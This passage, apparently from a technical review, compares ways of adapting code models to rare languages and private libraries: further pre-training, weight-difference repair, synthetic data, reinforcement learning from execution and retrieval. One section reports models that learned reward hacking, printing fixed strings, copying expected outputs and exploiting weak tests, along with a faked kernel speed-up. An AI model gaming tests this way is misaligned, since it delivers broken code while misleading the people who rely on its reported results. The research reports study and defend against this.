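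The low scores might only mean that the search had picked the wrong passages, so the researchers tested the model without relying on search. With GPT-4.1's help, they wrote a short manual covering every feature the benchmark's tasks required and put it in every prompt. A company could not tailor a manual this closely because it doesn't know its future tasks, so this is close to the most that documentation in a prompt could do for this model. The table shows the pass rates of Qwen 2.5 Coder, with 32 billion parameters, under each treatment. The last row shows the result of a repair that the researchers applied after further pre-training.

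| Treatment | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hard | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help (instruct model) | 6.5% | 0.4% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| Manual in the prompt | 15.6% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 6.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.7% | 3.0% | 34.7% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training (base model) | 33.0% | 12.5% | 41.6% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training and weight difference | 56.2% | 26.1% | 50.7% | 32.6% |

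Fine-tuning did better than the manual in every column, though only by two points on the MoonBit exercises. Further pre-training did better still, and much better on the hard problems. A smaller model, Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, solved 4.4% of the hard problems in Gleam and 19.9% in MoonBit after further pre-training. The average over both models and both languages is about 15%. After either kind of training, grammar errors made up less than a fifth of the failures, as they do in most better-known languages.

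Giagnorio and colleagues attribute the advantage of raw files over matched pairs to the amount of material, since few functions come with a description. The fine-tuned models had about an eighth as much Gleam to learn from as the further pre-trained ones, and less than a twentieth as much MoonBit. The experiment therefore shows that a team with little code, the kind of team the study addresses, can get more out of it by further pre-training, but not that raw text is better than pairs token for token.

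### Restoring the ability to follow instructions

Even after further pre-training on the domain's code, a base model does not reliably answer a developer's requests. An instruct model does, but Giagnorio and colleagues knew from earlier work that further pre-training damages this ability. The training loss rewards only the prediction of raw source files, not answers to questions. Each update therefore changes the weights that made the model helpful without rewarding it for staying that way.

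Another round of instruction training would repair the model, but it is expensive, and developers rarely publish the data they used for it. Giagnorio and colleagues used a cheaper method from earlier research on language models, which needs only subtraction and addition. The developer of Qwen publishes both the base model and the instruct model made from it. The difference between their weights records what instruction training changed. The researchers added this difference to the base model that they had trained on Gleam or MoonBit:

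new weights = further pre-trained base + (instruct − original base)

Suppose one weight is 0.40 in the original base model, 0.46 in the instruct model and 0.37 after further pre-training on Gleam. The new value is 0.37 + (0.46 − 0.40) = 0.43. This takes so little compute that an ordinary processor can do it for every weight in the model. The result may not work, since the changes from two separate rounds of training could conflict.

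The repaired models did better than the further pre-trained base models in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of 12 points. On the hard problems, the average rose from about 15% to 25%. The repaired 8-billion-parameter model beat a fine-tuned model four times its size by an average of 12 points.

The gain was largest where further pre-training had helped least. The small model's score on the short Gleam exercises rose from 18.6% to 51.9%. Grammar errors in MoonBit fell from 645 to 171 in the large model but rose from 545 to 1,863 in the small one, even though the small model solved more problems overall and about as many as before on the hard set. The researchers suggest that the repair shifted some of the small model's limited capacity from grammar to following the task.

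Even the best of these models still performs much worse in Gleam and MoonBit than in Python. Qwen 2.5 Coder solves 71% of the same hard problems in Python, so training and repair together closed about 37% of the gap in Gleam and 46% in MoonBit. The method also requires both the base and instruct weights, so it can't be used with a closed model such as GPT-6.2 or Claude, or with an open model whose developer has published only the instruct version.

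### Industry models and the general models that followed them

Companies have trained models on specialist languages for several years, and an early attempt focused on COBOL, which still runs much of banking and government. Bloop's *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* introduced COBOLEval, a set of 146 short exercises, and mAInframer-1, a series of open models fine-tuned to write COBOL. Bloop reported that these models outperformed GPT-4. *COBOL-Coder* later reported that the 13-billion-parameter mAInframer solved 11.64% of the exercises and GPT-4 solved 15.75%, so the advantage Bloop found is uncertain.

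*COBOL-Coder* comes from FPT Software and Concordia University, and most of the work went into its training data. The researchers collected 40,829 COBOL files from GitHub and tried to compile each one. When a file failed, GPT-4o tried up to three times to repair it from the error messages. This left 31,492 programs that compiled, with 38.4 million tokens in total. The researchers considered that far too few, so they had GPT-4o translate Java programs into COBOL. They kept a translation only if it compiled, if a model judged that it did the same job as the Java, and if translating it back produced something close to the original. This added 173,042 pairs of programs. A model also turned textbooks and technical websites into 153,415 questions and answers. The complete set has about 885 million tokens, and about 4% of them are real COBOL from GitHub.

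Training on this material raised Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B from 2.74% to 49.33% on COBOLEval, compared with 16.40% for GPT-4o. On Java-to-COBOL translation, it rose from zero to 34.93%, compared with 2.18% for GPT-4o. However, the trained model solved only two of 46 harder tasks (4.35%). The method also depends on a general model that already writes passable COBOL, because GPT-4o produced the translations used for training. Giagnorio and colleagues point out that this method cannot produce training data for Gleam or MoonBit when the translating model does not know the language, and the same would apply to Shiftbook.

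In quantum computing, general models have overtaken at least one specialist. *Qiskit Code Assistant* (2024) describes IBM's first model for writing Qiskit code. On Qiskit HumanEval, a benchmark of quantum programming exercises, that fine-tuned model solves about 47% of the tasks at the first attempt. Recent general models solve 60% to 65%, and the best of them reaches 85% when it can run its code and revise it after errors. IBM still trains its models on Qiskit code. According to the documentation of IBM's *Qiskit Code Assistant*, the service now uses a newer 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, which IBM improved by extended pre-training and fine-tuning on Qiskit code, Python code changes and chat. The 47% score is for the older model, so it is weak evidence of how the current one would compare.

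For COBOL the answer is less certain. *COBOL-Coder* compared its models only with GPT-4, GPT-4o, the open GPT-oss-120B and older or smaller models. GPT-oss-120B was the newest general model in the comparison and solved just 4.11% of COBOLEval, so newer models are not necessarily better at COBOL. Factory, a software vendor, tested later general models on *Legacy Bench*, a harder benchmark of agents on old languages, where GPT-5.3-Codex had the best COBOL score, at 34.8%. The agents were far more successful at translating Fortran programs to C++ than at writing new Fortran, which suggests that they understood the old language better than they could write it. Training on the language should help with that kind of weakness.

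The newest figures are higher, though they average over several languages. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests models on rebuilding working programs in another language and includes COBOL. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83% on 29 October 2026, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. The results aren't directly comparable, but a specialist model that solves two of 46 harder tasks would be unlikely to match those models on whole programs.

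This history weakens the case for training in some domains more than others. Qiskit is public, so the developers of general models train on more Qiskit code with each release, and a company that makes its own Qiskit model has to keep training new ones to stay ahead. The haulage company does not have this problem, because its code never reaches an outside model's training data. A general model that was not trained on Shiftbook code can still beat a private one on Shiftbook if it is good enough at reading documentation.

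### Too little code, and code that keeps changing

The most common practical objection to training is a lack of data. *Learning from Execution* (2026), which works on private libraries without training, describes training as often impractical because there are few examples to learn from and the library's functions keep changing. A private library may have a few hundred pages of documentation and a handful of programs that use it.

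Advocates of training reply that a model can write the missing examples. Zhang and colleagues tried the straightforward method with DeepSeek-V3, giving it the documentation for ndonnx, a Python library for array calculations, and asking for exercises with solutions. Of the 200 results they inspected, almost half had obvious errors when run. About three-quarters used fewer than four of the library's functions, although real programs combine many.

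PriCoder builds its training examples in stages. A model first writes small tasks from the descriptions of one to five functions, favouring functions that few earlier examples use. It then combines two or three finished tasks into a harder one. After each step, a filter removes any code that has faulty syntax, crashes on automatically written tests or seems not to do what the task asked. This produced 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda, a library that runs Python on graphics processors. Each model wrote its own training data, so none of it came from a stronger model.

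On ndonnx, fine-tuning on PriCoder's examples raised the share of tasks Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B solved from 23.4% to 48.0%, while the same number of examples from the obvious method raised it only to 33.0%. On numba-cuda, PriCoder raised it from 16.0% to 35.6%. In five of six comparisons, trained models with no documentation in the prompt beat untrained models given the exact specifications of every function they needed. The exception was Qwen on ndonnx, where the untrained model with specifications solved 52.6% of tasks and the trained model solved 48.0%.

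Even small amounts of data helped. With 1,000 examples, the share of ndonnx tasks that DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved within five attempts rose from 33.3% to 50.6%, and with 40,000 it reached 68.5%. The examples also transferred between models. Examples written by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen raised a 14-billion-parameter version from 24.6% to 53.2%. This partly answers the complaint about change, since a company can reuse its examples when it moves to a newer model. When the library changes, however, the company has to rewrite some of the examples and retrain the model, while a retrieval system would only need the new page.

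*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that continuing a model's pre-training on a small collection of documents was ineffective, and proposed that a model first expand the collection into a much larger synthetic one. A single page states each fact only once, too seldom for a model to recall it reliably. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) had a model devise its own strategies for studying a document and write new texts using each one. These texts taught facts better than paraphrases or generated questions, probably because they were more varied. The generated questions were more likely to cover the answer to a given test question, so coverage alone does not explain what a model learns.

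Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, carried this much further. Their benchmark asks questions about 265 long texts, mostly stories, totalling under two million tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model generated up to 700 million tokens of synthetic text from them, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the result. With only one kind of synthetic text, accuracy levelled off below what the same model achieved with retrieval. With an equal mixture of generated questions and rewritten documents, it kept improving and reached 67.0%, against roughly 65% for retrieval. Han and colleagues think that the questions mainly teach a model how to recall facts, while the documents mainly teach the facts themselves. In support, they found that questions about medical records helped a model learn from documents about the stories.

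The improvement over retrieval is small for so much training, and none of Han and colleagues' three benchmarks involves code. Their estimate of how much text the training needs is more useful. To match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model needed about 102 times as much synthetic text as original text, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 813 times as much. If the same ratio held for a library with 100,000 tokens of documentation, the larger model would need about ten million tokens, which a company could easily generate. Trained models also improved when given retrieval, and the combination did 9.1% better than retrieval alone, in relative terms.

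### Forgetting and invented facts

Training can also damage what a model already knows. The best-known evidence is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which tested Google's PaLM 2-S on simple questions such as who founded an organisation or where a town is. The researchers asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

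The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at the other questions. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

A model that learned only new facts would end up about 8 points below the baseline, and one that learned only known facts would end up about 7 points above it. The effect was larger on questions the model had previously always answered correctly. When the researchers trained it only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, its accuracy on these questions fell to 55.8%. With early stopping, accuracy was 95.6%, but the model had learned few of the new facts by then. The researchers concluded that models get most of their facts from pre-training,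 and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. This fits the results for Gleam and MoonBit, where further pre-training taught more than fine-tuning.

Later work has confirmed the effect and looked for its cause. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of the people it had already learned about, while the model learned the new facts slowly. Mixing old facts back into the training data only partly helped.

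Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. There was no such fall when they left out the unknown facts, so the damage came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Using LoRA did little to prevent it.

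The damage depended on what the new facts resembled. When the model learned made-up facts about places with realistic invented names, it began to make mistakes about real cities. When similar facts were about random strings of characters, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million of them. Kaplan and colleagues infer that new facts overwrite old ones that the model stores in a similar way. If the same holds for code, teaching a model a private function called `reserve` would be riskier than teaching it one with an unusual name, because many public libraries have functions with similar names and purposes.

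Self-distillation was the remedy that worked best for them. They first trained the model briefly on known facts only and saved a copy. They then trained it on everything, with a penalty in the loss whenever its predictions moved away from the saved copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as before, within 1.5 points, and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. On a more realistic set of 15,000 instructions and answers, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. A company that trains a model on its own library could use the same penalty.

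Another approach is to fine-tune only on what the model already knows. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several versions of this. This approach avoids the problem, but on its own it doesn't help a company that wants to teach the model something new. It would make more sense after further pre-training has supplied the new facts.

All of this evidence concerns short factual questions, and the results for code are milder. Zhang and colleagues found that training on a private library made a model less likely to invent functions for it. On ndonnx, the share of calls to nonexistent functions fell from 26.3% to 4.3%, averaged over three models. They also tested the trained models on HumanEval and MBPP, which need neither of the libraries used in training. The pass rate fell by less than 3 points or rose slightly in ten of twelve comparisons, and fell by about 6 points in the other two, both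 with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

However, these tests would not detect the kind of damage that Kaplan and colleagues describe. HumanEval uses no outside libraries, and MBPP consists of short general exercises. A model that had learned ndonnx and begun to confuse its functions with those of NumPy, a much more widely used library for similar work, could still score well on both.

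## Training with feedback from compilers and tests

Further pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both need a lot of text. In reinforcement learning from execution, the model writes its own programs, a computer runs them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This may suit fields with little public code, because they often have a compiler, simulator or test suite that can score as many attempts as the available computing power allows. The haulage company may own only a few hundred Shiftbook functions, but it could write a few hundred scheduling problems with known correct schedules and have a model try each one dozens of times.

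On this view, a specialised field needs checkable tasks more than example answers, and many such tasks already exist. A program that reads a list of numbers and prints the largest has the same correct output in Fortran as in Python, so problems written for one language can be used to train a model in another.

### From a test result to a change in the weights

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. The model receives a task and writes several programs for it, choosing its tokens with some randomness so that the programs differ. The training system runs each program on the task's test inputs in a sealed-off environment and gives it a reward, in the simplest case 1 if every output is right and 0 otherwise. It then compares each reward with the average for the group:

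advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes four attempts at writing a function that moves a driver to the next free night shift, and only the first passes. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Attempt | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calls `reserve` and picks the right shift | 1 | +1.73 |
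| B | Calls `book`, which no longer exists, and crashes | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Sends the driver out after four hours' rest | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Contains a syntax error | 0 | −0.58 |

The trainer then moves the weights in the direction that increases

(1/G) · Σ advantageᵢ · log p(programᵢ | task)

where G is the number of attempts and p is the probability that the model gives to the whole program. For attempt A, this works like a step of supervised fine-tuning with A as the model answer, weighted by 1.73. For the other three the sign is negative, so the model becomes less likely to write them again. Practical versions also limit how far one update can shift a probability.

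The reward covers a whole program and does not show which part was at fault. Attempt C may contain a correct call to `reserve`, but the update makes every token in the attempt less likely. Over thousands of groups these errors tend to average out, because correct calls appear more often in passing attempts.

The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. If all four had failed, each reward would equal the mean, so each advantage would be zero and the weights would not change.

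### One checker for five languages

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) built a single checker that judges a program only by what it prints for a given input. To add a language, they wrote a short file containing the commands that install and run it and some advice for the prompt. OCaml and Fortran took about an hour each.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen 3 for each of five languages, on 5,369 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Each copy wrote 32 programs for each problem, about 170,000 in total. The table shows pass rates on 499 other contest problems for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

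| Language | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% | 9% | 25% |
| R | 10% | 15% | 9% | 19% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% | 0% | 17% |

Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 solved 22% of problems in Lua and 1% in Fortran. Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model of 2025, solved 6% in Fortran. The researchers left their advice about each language out of the test prompts, so the improvement came from changes to the weights. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because the shallower mistakes had been hiding them.

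Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's answers. They paid $96 for Claude Sonnet 4 to write Fortran solutions to 1,987 of the training problems. The fine-tuned model solved 3% of the test problems, compared with 15% after reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning solved only 12% itself, so many of its training answers were probably wrong. When no model writes a language well, feedback from a checker can be more useful for training than a stronger model's answers.

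### Circuits and graphics processors

Checking a circuit is harder than comparing printed output, because the result depends on clock and reset signals as well as on the inputs. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program for *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* that identifies the clock and reset signals in a correct Verilog circuit, then feeds the same random inputs to that circuit and to the model's version. The model receives a reward only if the two circuits' outputs always match.

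To create training tasks, researchers collected Verilog from GitHub and had one model describe each circuit in words and another, DeepSeek-R1, write a circuit from the description. They kept a task if the new circuit matched the original, since the description was then probably accurate. They first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on 87,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, including its reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on 3,100 harder tasks. On RTLLM, a set of circuit-design problems, the pass rate rose from 32.2% to 57.4% after fine-tuning and to 72.9% after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 64.8%.

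The fine-tuning raised the score on VerilogEval v2 from 31.3% to 65.2%, and reinforcement learning added less than four points. The method still required good code, because the checker needed a correct circuit to compare against in every task. A team with no trustworthy circuits of its own could not build these tasks.

Programmers use NVIDIA's CUDA language to write kernels, which are functions that run on a graphics processor. A kernel can be correct but slow, so its speed is worth checking too. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained ByteDance's Seed1.6 to replace operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with faster kernels. The original operation supplies the correct output, so they needed no kernels written by experts. They made 6,000 tasks, mostly by having a model chain PyTorch operations together.

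The reward was −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 for one more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 for one that also beat PyTorch's automatic optimiser by more than 5%. The model trained with this reward beat the optimiser on 96.8% of test tasks, compared with 60.4% when the reward was the raw speed-up, which varies widely between easy and hard kernels.

| Model | Correct kernels | Faster than PyTorch's optimiser |
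|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, untrained | 74.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Seed1.6 after training | 98.8% | 96.8% |

All four models worked as agents on the same 250 tasks, with the same tools and written instructions. The two commercial models, both from late 2025, could already write valid CUDA. The training mainly taught Seed1.6 how to make a CUDA kernel fast, which is closer to engineering expertise than to knowledge of the language's syntax.

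### When no attempt succeeds

The method is hard to apply to the languages it should help most, because a model that cannot write a working program gets zero reward on every attempt, and a group of attempts that all get zero does not change the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 real bugs from software repositories. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and after 146 steps its average reward was no higher than near the start.

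The success rate can start very low, however. Before training, Qwen 3 4B solved the Codeforces problems in Fortran on 0.09% of attempts (158 of about 170,000). At most 3% of its groups of attempts would have contained a success. That was enough for the model to start learning, and over the whole of training it succeeded on 6.64% of attempts. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had helped it a little by asking OpenAI's o3 to read some of its faulty Fortran and write advice for the prompt. Two smaller models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, did not improve, perhaps because the same problems were too hard for them.

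It is more dependable to teach the grammar first by supervised fine-tuning. Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026), in *Selective Left-Shift*, did this for Ballerina, a language for network services developed by their employer, WSO2. Stronger models wrote solutions and revised them after compiler errors or a failed test, and the researchers kept only programs that passed every test. Fine-tuning on fewer than 1,000 of these programs raised Qwen 3 8B's score from 4.4% to 56.0% on short exercises, but only from 2.9% to 9.9% on contest problems. Reinforcement learning on about 500 problems then raised the contest score to 25.0%. In Julia, fine-tuning cut the share of programs that failed to compile from 45.9% to 0.6%, so the later training could focus on whether programs gave the right answer.

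The choice of training problems also matters. Samaraweera and colleagues used Codeforces difficulty ratings to pick problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others. In Julia, the model scored 52.2% on the short exercises after training on problems of random difficulty, below the 57.9% it had reached with fine-tuning alone. After training on the chosen problems it scored 68.6%, though the figure is 63.5% in another of the paper's tables.

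Rare code can also destabilise training. CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of typical pre-training data, so Seed1.6 gave many tokens in its own kernels probabilities close to zero. Each update divides a token's new probability by its old one, and when both are around one in a billion, a rounding error can greatly distort the ratio. Dai and colleagues' first run collapsed after 17 steps. They fixed this by training the model first on single attempts, then fine-tuning it on its own successful sessions as an agent.

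This training is even harder to use for a private library, because it can only reinforce what the model happens to write. A model might produce correct Fortran syntax by chance, but it would rarely guess a private name such as `reserve`. The haulage company would have to put the documentation in the prompt or fine-tune on examples before the model could learn anything from the tests.

### Wrong programs that earn a reward

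Giving partial credit when few programs succeed can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without solving the problem. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave a reward of 0.2 to Lua programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong answer. The model learned to announce a "draft" and write a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out Codeforces problems, compared with 24.8% under the all-or-nothing reward. Credit for passing only the tests shown in the problem also failed, because the model copied the expected outputs into its code.

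Samaraweera and colleagues gave credit for each test passed and a smaller amount for compiling, but discarded any group of attempts in which none passed every test. Otherwise, they argue, training would reinforce the least bad of several wrong programs. The discarded groups contribute nothing to training, but choosing problems of the right difficulty keeps their number down.

A full reward shows only that code passed its tests, so training cannot teach the noticeboard convention unless a test checks for it. Where nobody has written tests, a model can write them. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team generated several candidate tests for each task and kept those on which most candidates agreed. Model-written tests may be poor in a specialist field. When Zhu and colleagues planted subtle bugs in circuits, a testbench written by DeepSeek-V3 caught 40%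 of them and their own rule-based one caught 65%, so even the better testbench would have given full reward to about a third of the faulty circuits.

Models do find such weaknesses. In *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a model learned to write very short programs that exploited odd cases in automatically generated tests, and the researchers stopped this by penalising it for drifting too far from the starting model. Dai and colleagues locked the files that test and time the kernels, and blocked calls to PyTorch's own versions of the operations. They mention that an earlier CUDA system from Sakana AI had the same problem. One of its kernels had a reported speed-up of 150 times, but someone who timed it found it three times slower than the original.

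In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to game the reward in a small test environment also did so on HumanEval exercises and, less often, on harder problems from the practice site LeetCode. A specialist model trained on tests it can game might therefore also become less trustworthy on ordinary code.

### Fields where checking is slow or impossible

This training takes a lot of compute even when the checker is fast. Zhu and colleagues' simulator checked 15 circuits a second, but the reinforcement learning took 127 hours on 16 GPUs, more than three times the compute of the fine-tuning before it. Dai and colleagues set aside 128 GPUs to run and time kernels, because other work on the same GPU would have distorted the timings. If each check took an hour, as a modest scientific simulation might, 170,000 attempts would need about 19 years of machine time. Fields with checks that slow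 would need smaller test cases that run in seconds, and those may miss important errors.

An alternative is a reward that is easier to compute because it doesn't require running the code. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, applied this to libraries that have changed since a model's training. They took real changes from the release notes of data-science libraries, had GPT-4 write the same code for the old and new versions, and had human experts check the pairs. The model was given the old code and a note about the change, and had to write the new code. Its reward depended on how closely its text matched the expected answer, with a penalty for code that did not parse.

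The models were tested on a different task, writing a function from a description, with a note in the prompt about an invented change to a real library. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B's score from 67.3% to 78.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same material raised it only to 69.4%. For DeepSeek-Coder 7B, reinforcement learning raised the score from 59.1% to 63.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 53.4%. On a stricter version of HumanEval, which tests general coding, the Qwen model lost about 2 points after reinforcement learning and more than 11 after fine-tuning.

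This training taught the model to follow descriptions of interface changes. It did not put the new interfaces into the weights, since the test prompts described every change. Before training, the model often ignored the description and wrote the call it had learned earlier, as the models that Ashik and colleagues tested sometimes did. This training may suit a company whose library changes every month, because the trained model only needs a new description after each release.

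Rewarding similarity to the reference program also avoided groups in which every attempt scored zero. With the same algorithm, Wu and colleagues' model gained 7.4 points when rewarded for similarity but 1.1 when rewarded only for an exact match, probably because all the attempts in a group often failed to match and so got the same score. However, a similarity reward can give a low score to a correct program that looks quite unlike the reference. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever possible.

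### Whether the gains carry over

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tested whether models trained on contest problems had learned the language or only how to solve contest problems in it. They used HumanEval exercises translated into Lua, Julia and R. These exercises ask for a function instead of a program that reads and prints text. The 8-billion-parameter models improved from 63% to 68% in Lua, 53% to 61% in Julia and 44% to 52% in R. The training therefore helped on a different kind of task, though these gains of 5 to 8 points were smaller than the 10 to 16 points the models gained on contest problems.

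This training can improve a model on contest problems but make it worse on short exercises. When the researchers trained the smaller model on easy MBPP exercises instead, it improved on Lua contest problems, but its score on the translated Lua exercises fell from 61% to 51%. The same happened in Ballerina, where reinforcement learning raised the contest score from 9.9% to 25.0% but lowered the score on short exercises from 56.0% to 49.7%.

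Training a model on one rare language can also make it worse at others. In experiments by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on Lua dropped from 10% to 3% in R and from 10% to about 7% in Julia. The losses were smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model. Python scores held up fairly well, and the researchers concluded that their training does not lower performance in other languages, despite the drops in R and Julia. A company that wants help in several specialist languages may need a separate model for each, or one model trained on a mixture of tasks from all of them.

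Gains on held-out tasks can partly reverse during training, even within one kind of task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. When the reward included credit for partial progress, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then slipped to 0.539 by the end, while the reward on the training tasks reached 0.752.

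The graphics-processor result covers only one kind of CUDA work, writing a faster replacement for a PyTorch operation. Dai and colleagues removed training tasks that closely resembled a test task, but the tasks in both sets were all of this kind. They did not test whether the model had become better at other CUDA work, such as finding a fault in a large existing program.

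## The case for retrieving documentation and examples

People who favour retrieval would rather keep new knowledge in documents than train it into a model. If Shiftbook's developers rename `reserve` again, somebody can correct the page, and the next request will use the corrected version. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* that a team can update or replace its documents without altering the model.

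Retrieval also lets a developer who doubts a line of code check the documents the model was given, whereas nobody can look up where a model's weights learned a function's name. The same documents work with any model, including closed ones, so a company can keep using them when it switches supplier. *DomAgent* (Wang, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), a project of Chalmers University and the truck maker Volvo, describes fine-tuning as often impractical because it is expensive to develop and maintain, and puts the share of deployed language-model software that uses retrieval at about 51%.

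The case for retrieval depends on the assumption that a model that writes good Python can use an unfamiliar Python library when given its documentation, much as an experienced programmer can.

### How a page reaches the prompt

A retrieval pipeline starts by splitting documents into passages, because a long page can bury the one useful line. In *CODERAG-BENCH*, Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of doing this on short exercises with StarCoder2, a small model. Its pass rate was 6.7% with whole web tutorials in the prompt, 27.4% with only the first part of each tutorial, and 31.1% with passages cut before the search. Passages of 200 to 800 tokens generally worked best. StarCoder2 scored 31.7% with no documents, so even well-cut tutorials did not help it on these easy tasks.

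Next, the pipeline scores every passage against the request. The older method, BM25, counts shared words. A common version gives a passage this score, adding one term for each word in the request:

score = Σ IDF · f·(k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁·(1 − b + b·L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L̄ is the average length. Wang, Asai and colleagues set the constants k₁ and b to 1.2 and 0.75. IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare the word is:

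IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages in the store and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the Shiftbook documentation has 200 passages, of which 150 contain "shift" and four contain `reserve`. The IDF of "shift" is 0.29 and that of `reserve` is 3.80, so a match on `reserve` counts 13 times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its IDF times 1, a word that occurs three times contributes its IDF times 1.57, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2.

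BM25 can't connect words that differ. A developer who asks to "move a driver to the next free night shift" has not typed `reserve`, so the most valuable match never happens. An embedding is meant to solve this. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The pipeline then compares the request's vector q with each passage's vector d by the cosine of the angle between them:

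cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| |d|)

The formula multiplies the vectors number by number, adds the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. For q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), this gives 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, so the vectors point in nearly the same direction. If d is (4, −3), the result is zero. Real vectors contain many more numbers, with 3,072 in one OpenAI model.

The pipeline keeps the k best passages (k is often five) and puts them in the prompt. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the prompt starts with the numbered passages, followed by an instruction to complete the problem with their help, and then the unfinished code. A larger k makes it more likely that the right passage is included, but also adds more irrelevant text. Other systems look up exact function names or follow a graph of which code calls which, and Tao and colleagues describe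 hybrids that combine several kinds of search.

The evidence on whether BM25 or embeddings work better is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that BM25 put the right page among the first five for 72% to 94% of tasks, while OpenAI's embeddings did so for 21% to 72%. With the small models that Yang and colleagues tested, BM25 gave the largest gains on two of three datasets. But when Wang, Asai and colleagues searched the documentation of Python libraries, BM25 did much worse than the best embeddings. On a measure of how high the right pages ranked, BM25 scored 5.2 and 6.7 out of 100 on two sets of tasks, while the best embeddings scored 33.1 and 37.1.

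The difference probably comes from the requests. Chen and colleagues used code as the request, and the right page contained the same code as an example, so the two shared many words. The library tasks mostly started from a description of a goal. BM25 may therefore work better for a developer who has written half a function than for one who describes a goal in plain English.

### The most that retrieval can add

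A retrieval system can fail because it does not find the right page or because the model does not use the page correctly. Suppose that a search finds the right Shiftbook page for 70% of requests, and that the model writes correct code 60% of the time with the page and 10% of the time without it. The overall pass rate is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

A perfect search would raise the success rate only to 60%, because the model fails 40% of the time even with the right page. If the company kept the same search but used a model that succeeded 80% of the time with the right page, the rate would be 59%, almost the same gain. The calculation also assumes that a wrong page does no harm. If a wrong page cut the original model's chance of success from 10% to 5%, the overall rate would be 43.5%.

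Measuring the most a real system could gain from retrieval takes three runs: one with no documents, one with the documents its search finds, and one with the right documents supplied by hand.

### CodeRAG-Bench and the least-used libraries

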